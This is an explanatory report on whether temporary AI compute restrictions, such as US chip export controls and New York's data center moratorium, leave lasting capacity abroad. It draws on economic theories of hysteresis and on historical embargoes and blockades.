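# Do temporary limits on AI computing create lasting capacity abroad?

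## The two kinds of restriction and how lasting capacity is measured

Training and running modern AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips. The processing power of those chips is called compute, and a compute restriction is any government limit on acquiring, hosting, renting or using it. Critics often argue that these restrictions create lasting capacity abroad because other countries respond by building their own chips, data centers or AI firms, which remain after the restriction ends. If the critics are right, a restriction of a few years could leave the government that imposed it permanently worse off.

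Critics make this argument against two kinds of restriction. The first denies chips to a rival to keep the home country ahead. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, argues that US export controls have sped up China's efforts to close the gap, while the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) calls that view a myth. The second slows AI at home. When New York State paused large data centers in July 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the move "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026).

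A freeze at home that prompted other countries to build chip factories would make a later agreement to restrain AI harder to enforce, in addition to risking the home country's lead. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments could jointly restrain advanced AI if they came to think it too dangerous. The plan relies on the fact that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so inspectors could track new ones. If production spread to many more places, tracking would become much harder, and Barnett rates that loss as difficult to reverse.

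### Denying chips and freezing construction

Denial works through export controls, which require a government license to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. On October 7, 2022, the United States placed broad controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, tightened them a year later. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the current example, a November 2026 rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to rent the chips they may not buy.

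A freeze at home is usually a moratorium, a time-limited halt to new building or activity. New York, for example, currently bars large new data centers for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect its environment and power grid (Associated Press, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*).

Denying chips to foreign buyers gives them a reason to make substitutes. A construction freeze leaves the world's chip supply unchanged but removes a place to put the chips, so it is likely to cause leakage, the movement of restricted activity to another jurisdiction. One bill in Congress would impose both restrictions. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt AI data center construction nationwide and ban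 exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The export ban would block the easiest form of leakage for American chips, but it would also give the excluded countries a reason to produce their own.

### What counts as temporary

Some restrictions have an end date, as New York's does. Others had none, but the government later withdrew or loosened them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), certain chip exports to China moved in January from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, was never enforced. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the agency first announced that it would not apply the rule and then rescinded it in the November package. Suspensions can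 also have end dates, as when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year, in November 2025, a rule that extended controls to the affiliates of certain listed companies.

People can also treat a restriction still in force as temporary. A chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so investors have good reason to build one if they expect the ban to last or to return after a pause, but little reason if they expect American chips to be back next year. Current signs point toward more limits. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes a White House adviser promising tighter controls if Washington confirms that its most advanced chips have reached China. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers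 even where Washington eased its rules. New York developers face similar uncertainty. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stringent data center regulations is on its way to the governor, so the end of the moratorium may not restore the earlier conditions.

### The supply chain and who controls it

No single country makes an AI chip from start to finish. The table below summarizes Marciniak's (2026) account, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, of a chip's path from specification to use in a data center.

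| Stage | What happens there | Leading firms | Where control lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialized design software | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Synopsys and Cadence for the software | United States |
| Chipmaking tools | Machines deposit, etch and inspect layers of material; extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns | ASML for EUV; Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron for other tools | Netherlands for EUV; United States and Japan for much of the rest |
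| Materials | Suppliers provide pure silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR | Japan |
| Fabrication | A factory, or fab, builds the circuits on the wafer | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacked memory beside the processor feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Packaging | The processor and its memory become one unit | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan above all |
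| Software | Developers write AI programs for a particular family of chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Data centers | Operators connect thousands of chips and rent them out or use them | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China | United States; China at home |
| Power | Utilities or on-site plants supply electricity | Local utilities and grid operators | Each host country |

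Several of these stages are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that those companies or their governments can stop everyone downstream. EUV lithography is the clearest case, because only ASML makes the machines. A foreign government can rarely withhold electricity, but a slow grid connection can leave finished chips idle.

Making a chip requires every stage of production, so strength in one stage does not make a country independent. Marciniak notes that a second chip designer adds little if both designers rely on the same fab, packaging line and memory supplier. China has large capacity in older kinds of chips, assembly and cloud services, but it remains short of several advanced inputs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier AI, and notes that even those two rely on foreign lithography and Taiwanese fabrication.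 A country that loses access to EUV machines cannot switch to another seller at a somewhat higher price, as buyers in many markets can, because there is no other seller.

That makes denial powerful at first, but Marciniak expects its power to weaken over time as restrictions encourage stockpiling, subsidies, domestic research and parallel supply chains. This is the general form of the critics' argument. It leaves open how long the process takes and whether the new suppliers survive once the old ones return.

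### Three kinds of foreign capacity

Writers on this subject variously use "foreign capacity" to mean data centers, chip production, or people, firms and software abroad. A restriction can increase one of these while reducing another, and some last much longer than others.

**Data centers abroad.** A data center can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by customers in a third. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China hosted 15%. Epoch AI also reports that five American companies owned 71% of global compute at the end of 2025, including their chips in other countries. If a US freeze leads Microsoft to build in Canada instead, Canada gains a data center, jobs and some legal authority over the site, but an American company still runs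 it. The US government also keeps some control over the hardware. Under the November 2026 rule, as the National Law Review describes it, chips already installed abroad can need new US authorization if the data center starts serving restricted customers. Most of that control would not extend to a Chinese-owned site with Chinese chips.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that data center operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. Sales shift to newer chips even faster. By January 2026, Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The building and its grid connection can serve later generations of chips. A foreign data center therefore lasts only if its owner chooses to install new chips as the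 old ones go out of date.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A foreign site that a developer approves on the first day of a one-year freeze would therefore normally open after the freeze had ended. While it lasts, a short freeze can change only where developers choose to build.

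**Chip production abroad.** Chip production is the slowest kind of capacity to build. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. This capacity also seems slow to disappear, although a production line falls behind the frontier long before it stops being useful. TSMC earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from its more advanced processes (7 nanometers and below), according to Marciniak, but older lines still make chips for cars and industrial equipment, as well as the supporting chips around an AI processor. A fab that a government paid for during a ban may therefore run for many years after the ban ends without making competitive AI chips.

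**People, firms and software abroad.** Know-how is hard to take back once it has spread, but any particular piece of it loses value fast. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, and at the high end about 28. A team abroad that learned the best methods of 2024 and then stopped learning would gain little from them now, so lasting capacity depends on an active group of researchers and firms. Software habits can also last, because a developer who changes chips may have to rewrite programs and retrain engineers. This protects Nvidia today and would protect a Chinese rival once enough developers had switched to its chips.

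### Three questions for every case

Each case below is judged by whether foreign capacity rose, whether the restriction caused the rise, and whether the added capacity remained after the restriction ended.

The second question needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Call actual foreign capacity at a given time *A*, and the capacity that would have existed without the restriction *N*. The restriction's effect is *A* − *N*, and the effect persists if this difference stays above zero after the restriction ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country starts with 100 units of compute and has 200 when a ban ends, but would have reached 170 anyway. Capacity rose by 100, and the ban caused 30 of that. If four years later the country has 260 units and would otherwise have had 250, then 10 of the 30 remain. Citing the full rise of 100 would overstate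 the lasting effect tenfold. *A* − *N* can also be negative. If the country would have reached 240 units without the ban, then the ban left it 40 units lower, even though its capacity doubled.

The choice of unit can change the answer. Chips differ so much in power that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates, as reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, that China received 18% of the AI chips supplied worldwide between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10% of the compute, so the average chip reaching China had at most about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. A country's compute can also grow while its share falls. Other countries added a great deal of compute over those years but fell further behind the United States, whose share of new compute was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half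 of 2026, according to the same estimates.

A fair test of whether data center capacity lasted has to wait at least one replacement cycle, or three to six years, after the limit ends. The main US controls on China date only from 2022, and most are still in force, so direct evidence on whether capacity lasts has to come largely from older restrictions on other goods.

### Why the counterfactual is hard

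FDD points out that Beijing has put state money into China's chip industry since 2014, eight years before the US controls of October 2022. The controls therefore didn't create China's chip drive, and some of the growth since 2022 would have happened without them. They could still have made the drive bigger or more successful. A government can subsidize domestic chips for years while its companies keep buying better ones from abroad, but a ban stops them from doing so.

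Huawei's experience fits the more careful claim. ITIF recounts that TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in Taiwan in 2019. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, where a slightly improved version was being made by 2022. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* dates Huawei's effort to free itself from American technology to the 2019 cutoff. The restriction plainly changed where Huawei got its chips, but that doesn't show that China as a whole gained chipmaking capacity. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that China ended up with much less than it would have had without US controls. According to the article, if the US had not pressured the Dutch government, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more afterward. State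 investment would have followed, and SMIC would likely have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind only TSMC.

Nobody can observe that alternative history. Its most doubtful part is demand, since Chinese AI companies with free access to Nvidia's best products might have bought few chips from SMIC. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) makes a looser argument, easily confused with the critics' claim, that export controls have had limited long-run success in stopping the spread of technology. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that controls help the rivals they fail to stop.

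A ban on foreign chips also brings customers to domestic producers, while a ban on chipmaking tools keeps those producers from meeting the demand. The United States imposed both kinds of restriction in October 2022, and China's output since then reflects their combined effect.

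## Economic theory: when a temporary shock has permanent effects

Economists usually expect the effects of a temporary change to fade once the change ends. If a ban on imported chips raises the price of local ones, local producers expand. When imports return, the price falls, local producers shrink, and the added capacity *A* − *N* goes back to zero. Hysteresis occurs when an effect does not reverse after its cause goes away. Economists developed most theories of hysteresis to explain strong currencies, closed markets and rival technologies, but the theories also apply to export bans because in each case a producer can temporarily sell at a profit where it otherwise could not.

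### Costs that a firm cannot get back

The dollar rose steeply between 1980 and 1985, which made foreign goods cheap in the United States and drew in foreign firms. Many American businesspeople worried that those firms would stay even after the dollar fell. *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) uses sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the market, to explain why they might stay.

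In the model, a foreign firm decides each period whether to sell in the United States. Entering requires heavy spending on marketing, distribution and reputation, while staying requires less. The firm therefore needs a higher exchange rate to enter than to stay. Between those two rates, a firm already in the market stays and a firm outside it stays out, so current sales depend on what happened earlier. Economists call this path dependence. A large currency swing can bring in a firm that stays after the rate returns to its earlier level, while small swings have no lasting effect.

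Slow adjustment would look similar for a few years, but imports would eventually fall back. In the model, they stay higher even if the dollar returns to its old level and never moves again, which *Hysteresis In Import Prices* calls the beachhead effect. Baldwin and Krugman also show that the effect does not average out across many industries, because sunk costs create a range of exchange rates at which no firm enters or exits.

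The model has only one potential foreign entrant in each industry, and it treats each period's exchange rate as a fresh random draw. Export bans are different, since investors form a view of how long a ban will last. A simple example with invented numbers brings that in. Suppose it costs a foreign chipmaker 100 to enter the market. It would earn 15 a year while a restriction keeps American chips out and 4 a year after they return. The discount rate is 10%, so 1.10 next year is worth 1.00 today. A profit of 15 a year forever is worth 150. When the restriction ends after *T* years, the firm loses 11 a year, which is worth 110 at that date. The value of entry is therefore

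*V* = 150 − 110 ÷ 1.1^*T*

| Expected length of the restriction | Value of entry | Does the firm pay 100 to enter? |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 40.0 | No |
| 1 year | 50.0 | No |
| 3 years | 67.4 | No |
| 5 years | 81.7 | No |
| 10 years | 107.6 | Yes |
| Permanent | 150.0 | Yes |

The firm enters if it expects the restriction to last more than about 8.3 years. It stays after the restriction ends because it still earns 4 a year and can't recover the 100 by leaving.

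Expected duration therefore matters more than actual duration. Suppose investors expect a restriction to last ten years and it ends after two. The chipmaker has made a bad investment, worth only 59.1, but it remains in business. If a government instead keeps extending a restriction until it has lasted ten years, while investors always expect it to end within three years, nobody enters, so the restriction creates no lasting capacity.

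### Waiting under uncertainty

Investors rarely know how long a restriction will last. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before they invest, and then endure long periods of losses before they quit. Dixit explains both behaviours by comparing investment to a financial option, a right to act later. A firm that has not invested can still wait for better information, and it gives up that right when it spends the money.

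Suppose the chipmaker faces a 60% chance that the restriction is permanent and a 40% chance that it ends after one year. Entering now is worth 150 in the first case and 50 in the second, or 110 on average, which leaves an expected gain of 10 after the entry cost of 100. If the firm waits a year, it can see whether the restriction is permanent and enter only if it is. Waiting has an expected gain of about 27 in today's money, so the firm waits even though entering now would be profitable on average.

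*Deindustrialization, Reindustrialization, and the Real Exchange Rate* reaches a similar result for a whole economy. When people see a shock as temporary, fewer resources move between industries, and uncertainty reduces the movement further. A government that leaves investors unsure how long its export ban will last may therefore delay foreign factories. The delay disappears if the foreign government guarantees purchases or covers losses, because the investor no longer bears the risk. Once a foreign chipmaker has entered the market, uncertainty also gives it a reason to stay when American chips return, because closing would mean giving up the profit it would make if the ban came back.

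### When the equipment wears out

Now suppose that the chipmaker's equipment wears out after five years instead of lasting forever. Five years of profit are worth 56.9 under the restriction but only 15.2 after it. If a new set of equipment costs 30, the firm replaces worn-out equipment during the restriction but not afterward. It uses its last set until the equipment wears out, then stops making chips. The engineers' know-how may still stay in the country if another employer can use it.

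Short-lived equipment also makes entry less likely. Entry under a ten-year restriction is worth 107.6, of which 15.4 comes from the years after the restriction ends. Without those years, entry is worth 92.2, which is less than it costs, so the chipmaker would need a subsidy or higher profits to enter.

AI hardware fits this case better than most infrastructure does. Marciniak compares today's AI investment with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Listed American telecommunications service companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002. Several of the companies that built fiber networks failed, but their networks became part of the later internet. AI chips lose value much faster than fiber, so a similar crash today would probably leave behind less equipment that stays useful.

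### Did the strong dollar leave a mark?

The dollar's fall after 1985 allowed a test of the sunk-cost theory. Krugman (1988), in *Long-Run Effects of the Strong Dollar*, found surprisingly little lasting damage. Manufacturing's share of American fixed investment was 31.7% in 1979 and 33.5% in 1985, so investment had not shifted away from the industries most exposed to foreign competition. Krugman also compared American exports and imports after mid-1984 with what incomes, prices and productivity would predict. Imports showed no clear shift, and exports were slightly better than predicted. The persistent trade deficit seemed to come from a long decline in America's productivity lead.

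That test used only national totals and data up to 1986, soon after the dollar had come down. Campbell (2020) compared American manufacturing sectors that were more and less exposed to trade, and also examined Canada, whose currency rose sharply in the mid-2000s. The study found that temporary currency shocks had surprisingly persistent effects on manufacturing. The sector comparison is the better guide, because less exposed sectors give some idea of what would have happened without the shock. Even so, Krugman's result is a reason not to assume hysteresis wherever sunk costs exist, because the strong dollar was a very large shock and national figures barely showed a lasting effect.

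### The value of a second supplier

A cutoff also changes what buyers will pay for. Suppose a cloud company buys all its chips from one country. A cutoff would cost it 200 in lost business, and using a second supplier for part of its needs would cost an extra 8 a year because that supplier's chips are worse. Before any cutoff, the company puts the yearly risk at 1%. A second supplier would then save it 2 a year on average, which is less than the extra cost, so it does not use one. After a cutoff, it raises its estimate to 10%. A second supplier now saves it 20 a year on average, so the company starts using one and keeps paying the extra 8 even after normal sales resume.

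The second supplier can survive this way without ever matching the first on price or quality. Buyers use it as insurance, so demand lasts as long as they fear another cutoff. A single announcement that sales may resume will probably not bring the 10% back down to 1%, especially if the government could restore the ban as quickly as it lifted it.

This kind of demand can also make a short restriction enough to bring in a new producer. In the earlier example, a three-year restriction made entry worth only 67.4. If nervous buyers raise the chipmaker's later profit from 4 to 9 a year, entry is worth 104.9 and the firm enters. It would also replace its worn-out equipment, because five years of profit at 9 a year are worth 34.1 and new equipment costs 30.

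Keeping a second supplier as insurance becomes more expensive as the technology gap grows. If the first supplier's next chip is twice as good and the second supplier's is not, the extra cost may rise from 8 to 25, and the buyer drops the second supplier. Buyers can also protect themselves by stockpiling chips, which does not support any foreign factory. A second supplier protects the buyer only if the government that imposed the first cutoff cannot cut it off too. A Canadian data center that uses American chips protects its customers against a construction freeze in the United States but does little against American export controls.

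### Learning by doing

In some industries, producers get better mainly by producing. Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, is an early source for the idea that such learning can lock in the pattern of trade. Juhász (2014) explains the mechanism in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*. Each firm's production adds to the experience of its whole national industry and lowers costs for all the firms in it. Firms ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much to produce. A country with a small head start therefore has lower costs, and firms elsewhere have no reason to enter, even if they could eventually become the better producers. Temporary protection can break the pattern by giving those firms customers while they learn.

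A learning curve shows how much a newcomer must produce to catch up. Suppose a producer's cost falls by 20% each time its cumulative output (everything it has ever made) doubles, and a follower's costs are twice the leader's. To halve its cost, the follower needs *n* doublings, where 0.8^*n* = 0.5. That is about 3.1 doublings, which would bring its cumulative output to 8.6 times the current level. Gaps this large do occur, since according to Juhász, French machine-spun cotton yarn cost about twice as much as British yarn when the Napoleonic Wars began.

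The leader is usually learning too. If its cumulative output doubles once while the follower is catching up, the follower needs about 4.1 doublings, or roughly 17 times its starting total. If both double at the same pace, the gap never closes. A newcomer can double its cumulative output quickly at first because it has made so little, but each doubling takes twice as many chips as the one before.

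Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, applied this reasoning to an earlier contest over chips. Japan first became a major chip exporter with the 16K RAM, a memory chip of the late 1970s. Early in production, often 95% of these chips did not work, and firms raised the yield by adjusting many details of the process. Rivals could copy a chip's design by photographing it, but the production details stayed within the firm, and sometimes within a single plant. Baldwin and Krugman used an estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by about 18%. At that rate, a follower with twice the leader's costs would have to increase its own cumulative output about 12-fold to reach the leader's current costs.

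American firms had about 72% of sales outside the United States and Japan but under 13% in Japan, which suggested that the Japanese market was closed to them in practice. Baldwin and Krugman built a simulation that matched actual prices and market shares from 1978 to 1983. When they removed the barrier, Japanese firms never entered the industry. Without protected sales at home, those firms would have produced less, so they would have learned less and had higher costs, which would have reduced their sales further. They were only about 6% less efficient than American firms at the same output. In the simulation, learning reduced costs enough that a closed home market could turn slightly less efficient firms into exporters.

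The result depends on how firms learn. If yields improve with time rather than with output, large producers have less of an advantage and the barrier matters less. Baldwin and Krugman also had to assume that firms compete less fiercely than standard theory predicts, and they treated each generation of memory chips as a separate competition. They present the simulation as a first attempt, but they do estimate what would have happened without the barrier. Most arguments about export controls include no such estimate.

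A foreign ban on chip sales closes a country's market more completely than Japan's informal barriers did, so it should help local chipmakers learn. A ban on chipmaking tools slows that learning, because those chipmakers make fewer chips.

### Lock-in and clusters

Hysteresis can arise among buyers when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an economic history encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway if its neighbors also use it, because trains can then run between the networks.

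*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models this with two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of users, one that prefers A and one that prefers B. Users arrive in random order, and each chooses whatever is best for them at that moment. Suppose the first kind values A 10 points more than B, and each past adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. Once B is more than 10 adopters ahead, even the people who prefer A choose B. Every newcomer then chooses B, so its lead keeps growing. If popularity instead makes a technology less attractive, for example by driving up the price of a scarce input, the market keeps returning to a mix of the two.

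Chance decides the winner in Arthur's model, but a ban could decide it more reliably. While A is unavailable, everyone has to choose B. If B is more than 10 adopters ahead when the ban ends, A does not recover, even if it is the better technology. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily undo such an outcome. Expectations can strengthen it, since people who think B will win have another reason to choose it now.

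In Arthur's model, users choose once and keep their choice, and nobody owns or sets the price of either technology. Neither assumption fits AI chips well, because operators replace their chips every few years and can reconsider each time, and Nvidia could cut its prices to win customers back. The theory fits software better, because the effort of switching gives developers a reason to stay with the same family of chips.

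Firms can also become locked in to a place. A chip factory benefits from having equipment engineers, chemical suppliers and packaging plants nearby, and those businesses benefit from being near the factory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trade and Geography* (2008), written for Paul Krugman's Nobel prize in economics, explains that the same forces determine what countries specialize in and where industry settles. Large plants make each unit more cheaply, so firms concentrate production in a few places. Shipping is costly, so they prefer places near their customers and suppliers, and their presence attracts more of both.

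Clusters make a temporary restriction less likely to have any effect, but make a large effect more likely to last. A company that moves abroad alone leaves its suppliers and pool of workers behind, so it has good reason to wait out a short restriction or return afterward. If a long restriction moves many related companies together, they form a new cluster, and no single company gains by going back. Taiwan's existing cluster is one reason other countries find it hard to start their own.

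### The infant-industry argument

Governments have used similar reasoning to defend tariffs for more than two centuries. Alexander Hamilton and the German economist Friedrich List both made the infant-industry argument, that a young industry may need shelter from established foreign rivals until it can compete. An export ban provides the same shelter, but the foreign rival's government imposes it.

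Economists judge such protection by two tests. John Stuart Mill's test requires that the protection be temporary and that the industry later survive without it. Charles Bastable added that the eventual benefits must exceed the earlier costs. In The 1991 Project's *Episode 2*, the economist Arvind Panagariya dates Bastable's test to 1887 and states it in terms of present value, so later profits must outweigh early losses after discounting. Protecting an industry that eventually makes money may therefore still have been a mistake.

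Only Mill's test bears on whether foreign capacity lasts. The chipmaker whose ten-year restriction ended after two years passes Mill's test because it stays in business, but it fails Bastable's because it spent 100 on something worth 59.1. Baldwin and Krugman's simulation of Japan's memory chip industry produced a similar result. Protection created lasting exporters, but Japanese buyers paid more for chips, and the country ended up about 5.5% worse off in that market than it would have been with open trade.

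Bastable's test still helps to explain what foreign governments do. A government that can buy chips freely has a reason not to build a chip industry if it expects the industry to cost more than it returns. Under a ban, the alternative to expensive local chips is few or no good ones, so building the industry may make more sense. The government may also value independence enough to accept the loss. Once imports return, it must decide whether to keep accepting that loss, and the industry may depend on that decision.

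### Forces that undo the effect

**A moving frontier.** By the time a producer catches up with today's technology, the leading producers may have moved on to something better. The average price of a 16K memory chip fell from $8.53 in 1978 to $1.05 in 1983, and by then the 64K chip was replacing it. Experience with one generation may help with the next, but a producer that stops investing will soon have nothing competitive to sell.

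New technology can also help a country that is behind. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers a theory of why technological leadership usually reinforces itself but sometimes passes to another country. In this theory, a major new technology often starts out worse than the mature one it will replace. The leader has high wages and long experience with the old methods, so it has little reason to switch. A country with lower wages and less experience gives up less by switching, and it can move ahead as the new technology improves. A ban that forces a country to try different chip designs or production methods could have this effect, but only if one of them proves better in the long run.

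A protected market may be too small for efficient production. Baldwin and Krugman simulated a trade war in which the United States and Japan each shut out the other's memory chips, and the price in Japan, the smaller market, rose from $1.47 to $2.19. A firm with such high costs could sell at home during the restriction but would lose its customers once imports returned.

The chipmaker in the example stays because it earns 4 a year after the restriction. If that figure includes a subsidy of 6, the firm would lose 2 a year without it and may close when the subsidy stops. Capacity that survives on subsidies depends on a government's continued willingness to pay, so it is weaker evidence of persistence than a firm that covers its own costs.

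Research teams may break up faster than factories close. *Reverse Hysteresis* (Weeds, 1999) found that firms may quickly abandon research projects with uncertain results as profitability falls, sometimes while the expected profit is still positive. This weakens the idea that know-how always outlasts equipment. Engineers who run a profitable factory can keep their skills, but a team working on the next generation of chips may lose its funding as soon as foreign chips return.

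When investors know when a temporary shock will end, they may start moving capital back beforehand. This happens in a model from Krugman's 1988 study of the dollar, in which moving capital between industries is slow and costly but nothing is permanently sunk. The economy eventually returns to its original state. Capacity that remains two or three years after a restriction may therefore be gradually disappearing.

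### Signs that capacity will last

*When and How Should Infant Industries Be Protected?* finds that the case for protecting an industry depends on how much it can still learn, the shape of its learning curve and how easily its product can replace the foreign one. Some of these factors also affect whether capacity lasts. The table below lists conditions an observer could check in a real case.

| What to look for | Why it favors persistence |
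|---|---|
| Investors expected the restriction to last for most of the time a plant needs to pay for itself | They were willing to commit money they could not recover |
| Much of the spending went into buildings, power connections and training | These outlast several generations of equipment |
| Local producers' cumulative output grew faster than the leader's | Their cost disadvantage shrank |
| The home market, or secure export markets, can support plants of efficient size | Costs stay competitive when imports return |
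| Producers cover their running and replacement costs without subsidies | They can stay in business and renew their equipment |
| Buyers still place orders with local producers when better imports are available | They are paying for insurance, or have built their software around the local product |
| Suppliers and skilled workers have gathered around the new producers | A single firm gains little by leaving |

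A long denial of chips to a large country could meet most of these conditions, provided that its chipmakers can get the tools to expand. A short construction freeze would meet few of them, because investors know roughly when it will end and a country learns little about making chips by hosting them. However, data center sites developed abroad during a freeze could outlast it.

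## Historical natural experiments: blockades, embargoes and divided markets

Theory explains how a temporary restriction could have lasting effects, but not how often it does. Wars and new borders provide some evidence, because they have closed markets that later reopened. The most useful cases are natural experiments, in which an event affects some places or industries more than similar ones for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Researchers can then use the less affected ones to help estimate *N*, the capacity that would have existed without the disruption.

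### Industries sheltered from imports

In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France had small cotton industries of about the same size. British inventors then mechanized spinning. One early machine, the spinning jenny, spun several threads at once, and by 1790 Britain had about 18,000 of them while France had 900. As Juhász recounts, the French knew about the machines. Industrial spies acquired designs, the government subsidized copies and mill owners recruited British engineers. But France lacked people with long experience of using the machines. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843.

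In 1806, Napoleon tried to cut Britain off from its European customers. The French navy was too weak to surround British ports, so he closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. Smugglers continued the trade by longer routes. In the north, they worked from the small island of Helgoland and from Gothenburg in Sweden, and French troops often kept them from landing their goods. In the south, Britain held Gibraltar and Malta, and a Spanish revolt against French rule in 1808 opened a land route over the Pyrenees. British yarn that had once reached northern France by a short sea crossing now had to come through Germany or southern Europe. Routes to southern France changed much less.

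Juhász used this difference to measure how much protection each region received. Shipping records in the newspaper Lloyd's List showed which ports British ships used. Sailing was far cheaper than land transport, so Juhász counted each kilometer at sea as 0.15 kilometers on land. On this scale, the average distance between London and a department (administrative district) of the French Empire rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometers.

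Juhász then compared spinning capacity in 88 of the Empire's 109 departments in 1803 and 1812, measured in spindles, the machine parts that each twist one thread. The Empire's total rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and capacity rose more where protection had risen more. The two leading departments were near Lyon in the south in 1803 and on the English Channel by 1812, when modern spinning firms near the Spanish border had gone bankrupt. Juhász estimated that moving a department from the 25th to the 75th percentile of added protection would raise its spindles per person by about as much as the average department had in 1812.

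Other wartime changes do not seem to explain the shift. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, did not move in the same way. Raw cotton came from outside Britain, and its price rose about equally in the north and south. Napoleon did not favor the industry either. He disliked its dependence on imported cotton, put high tariffs on raw cotton and offered a prize of a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead.

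Juhász found that the growth under the blockade had lasting effects. For each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of protection, it had two to three more in 1840 and five to six more in 1887. This contradicts the economic historian Eli Heckscher, who argued in 1922 that the blockade produced only short-lived "hothouse" growth. Leftover equipment can't explain the later spindles, because an early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages and wore out in about ten years. Mill owners must have replaced their machines several times in the same regions. Firms in departments that had gained more spindles also produced more per worker in 1840, as theories of learning by doing predict.

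Protection had a longer effect on where people spun cotton than on which regions had the most productive industry overall. In 1860, industrial value added per person, which is the value of output minus the cost of purchased inputs, was higher in the protected regions. By 1896, Juhász could no longer detect a difference. The 2018 version of the study likewise dates this benefit to the second half of the nineteenth century, "but not later."

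Tariffs and other barriers limited trade between Britain and France after the war, so these regional results don't show that French spinners could match British prices. Exports are better evidence. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports by 1828. Juhász also found that France and Belgium, both part of Napoleon's empire, still had larger cotton spinning industries in the mid-nineteenth century than other countries on the continent. In the smaller postwar sample, the added protection is only a weak predictor of 1812 capacity, so the size of the long-run effect is less certain than its direction.

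The United States lost most of its British imports in the same period. In December 1807, at President Thomas Jefferson's request, Congress barred American ships from sailing to foreign ports. The embargo lasted 15 months. Narrower bans followed, then the War of 1812 and a British blockade. Imports fell from $70 million in 1812 to $13 million in 1814, then rose to $134 million in 1816. *Trade Disruptions and America's Early Industrialization* (Davis and Irwin, 2024) measures the effects with an annual production index covering 27 industries, separating infant industries that competed with imports, such as cotton textiles, from industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding.

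The infant industries responded little to the 15-month embargo, but their output nearly tripled between 1811 and 1814. When British goods returned in 1815 and 1816, the infant industries' output fell by 22%. From 1817 onward, it was 13% higher than Davis and Irwin would have expected without the disruptions, so part of the gain survived. Output in the trade-dependent industries was 26% lower than expected, and total industrial output was 9% lower. A simpler comparison with earlier trends gives larger differences for the 1820s, roughly 20 to 40% in each group.

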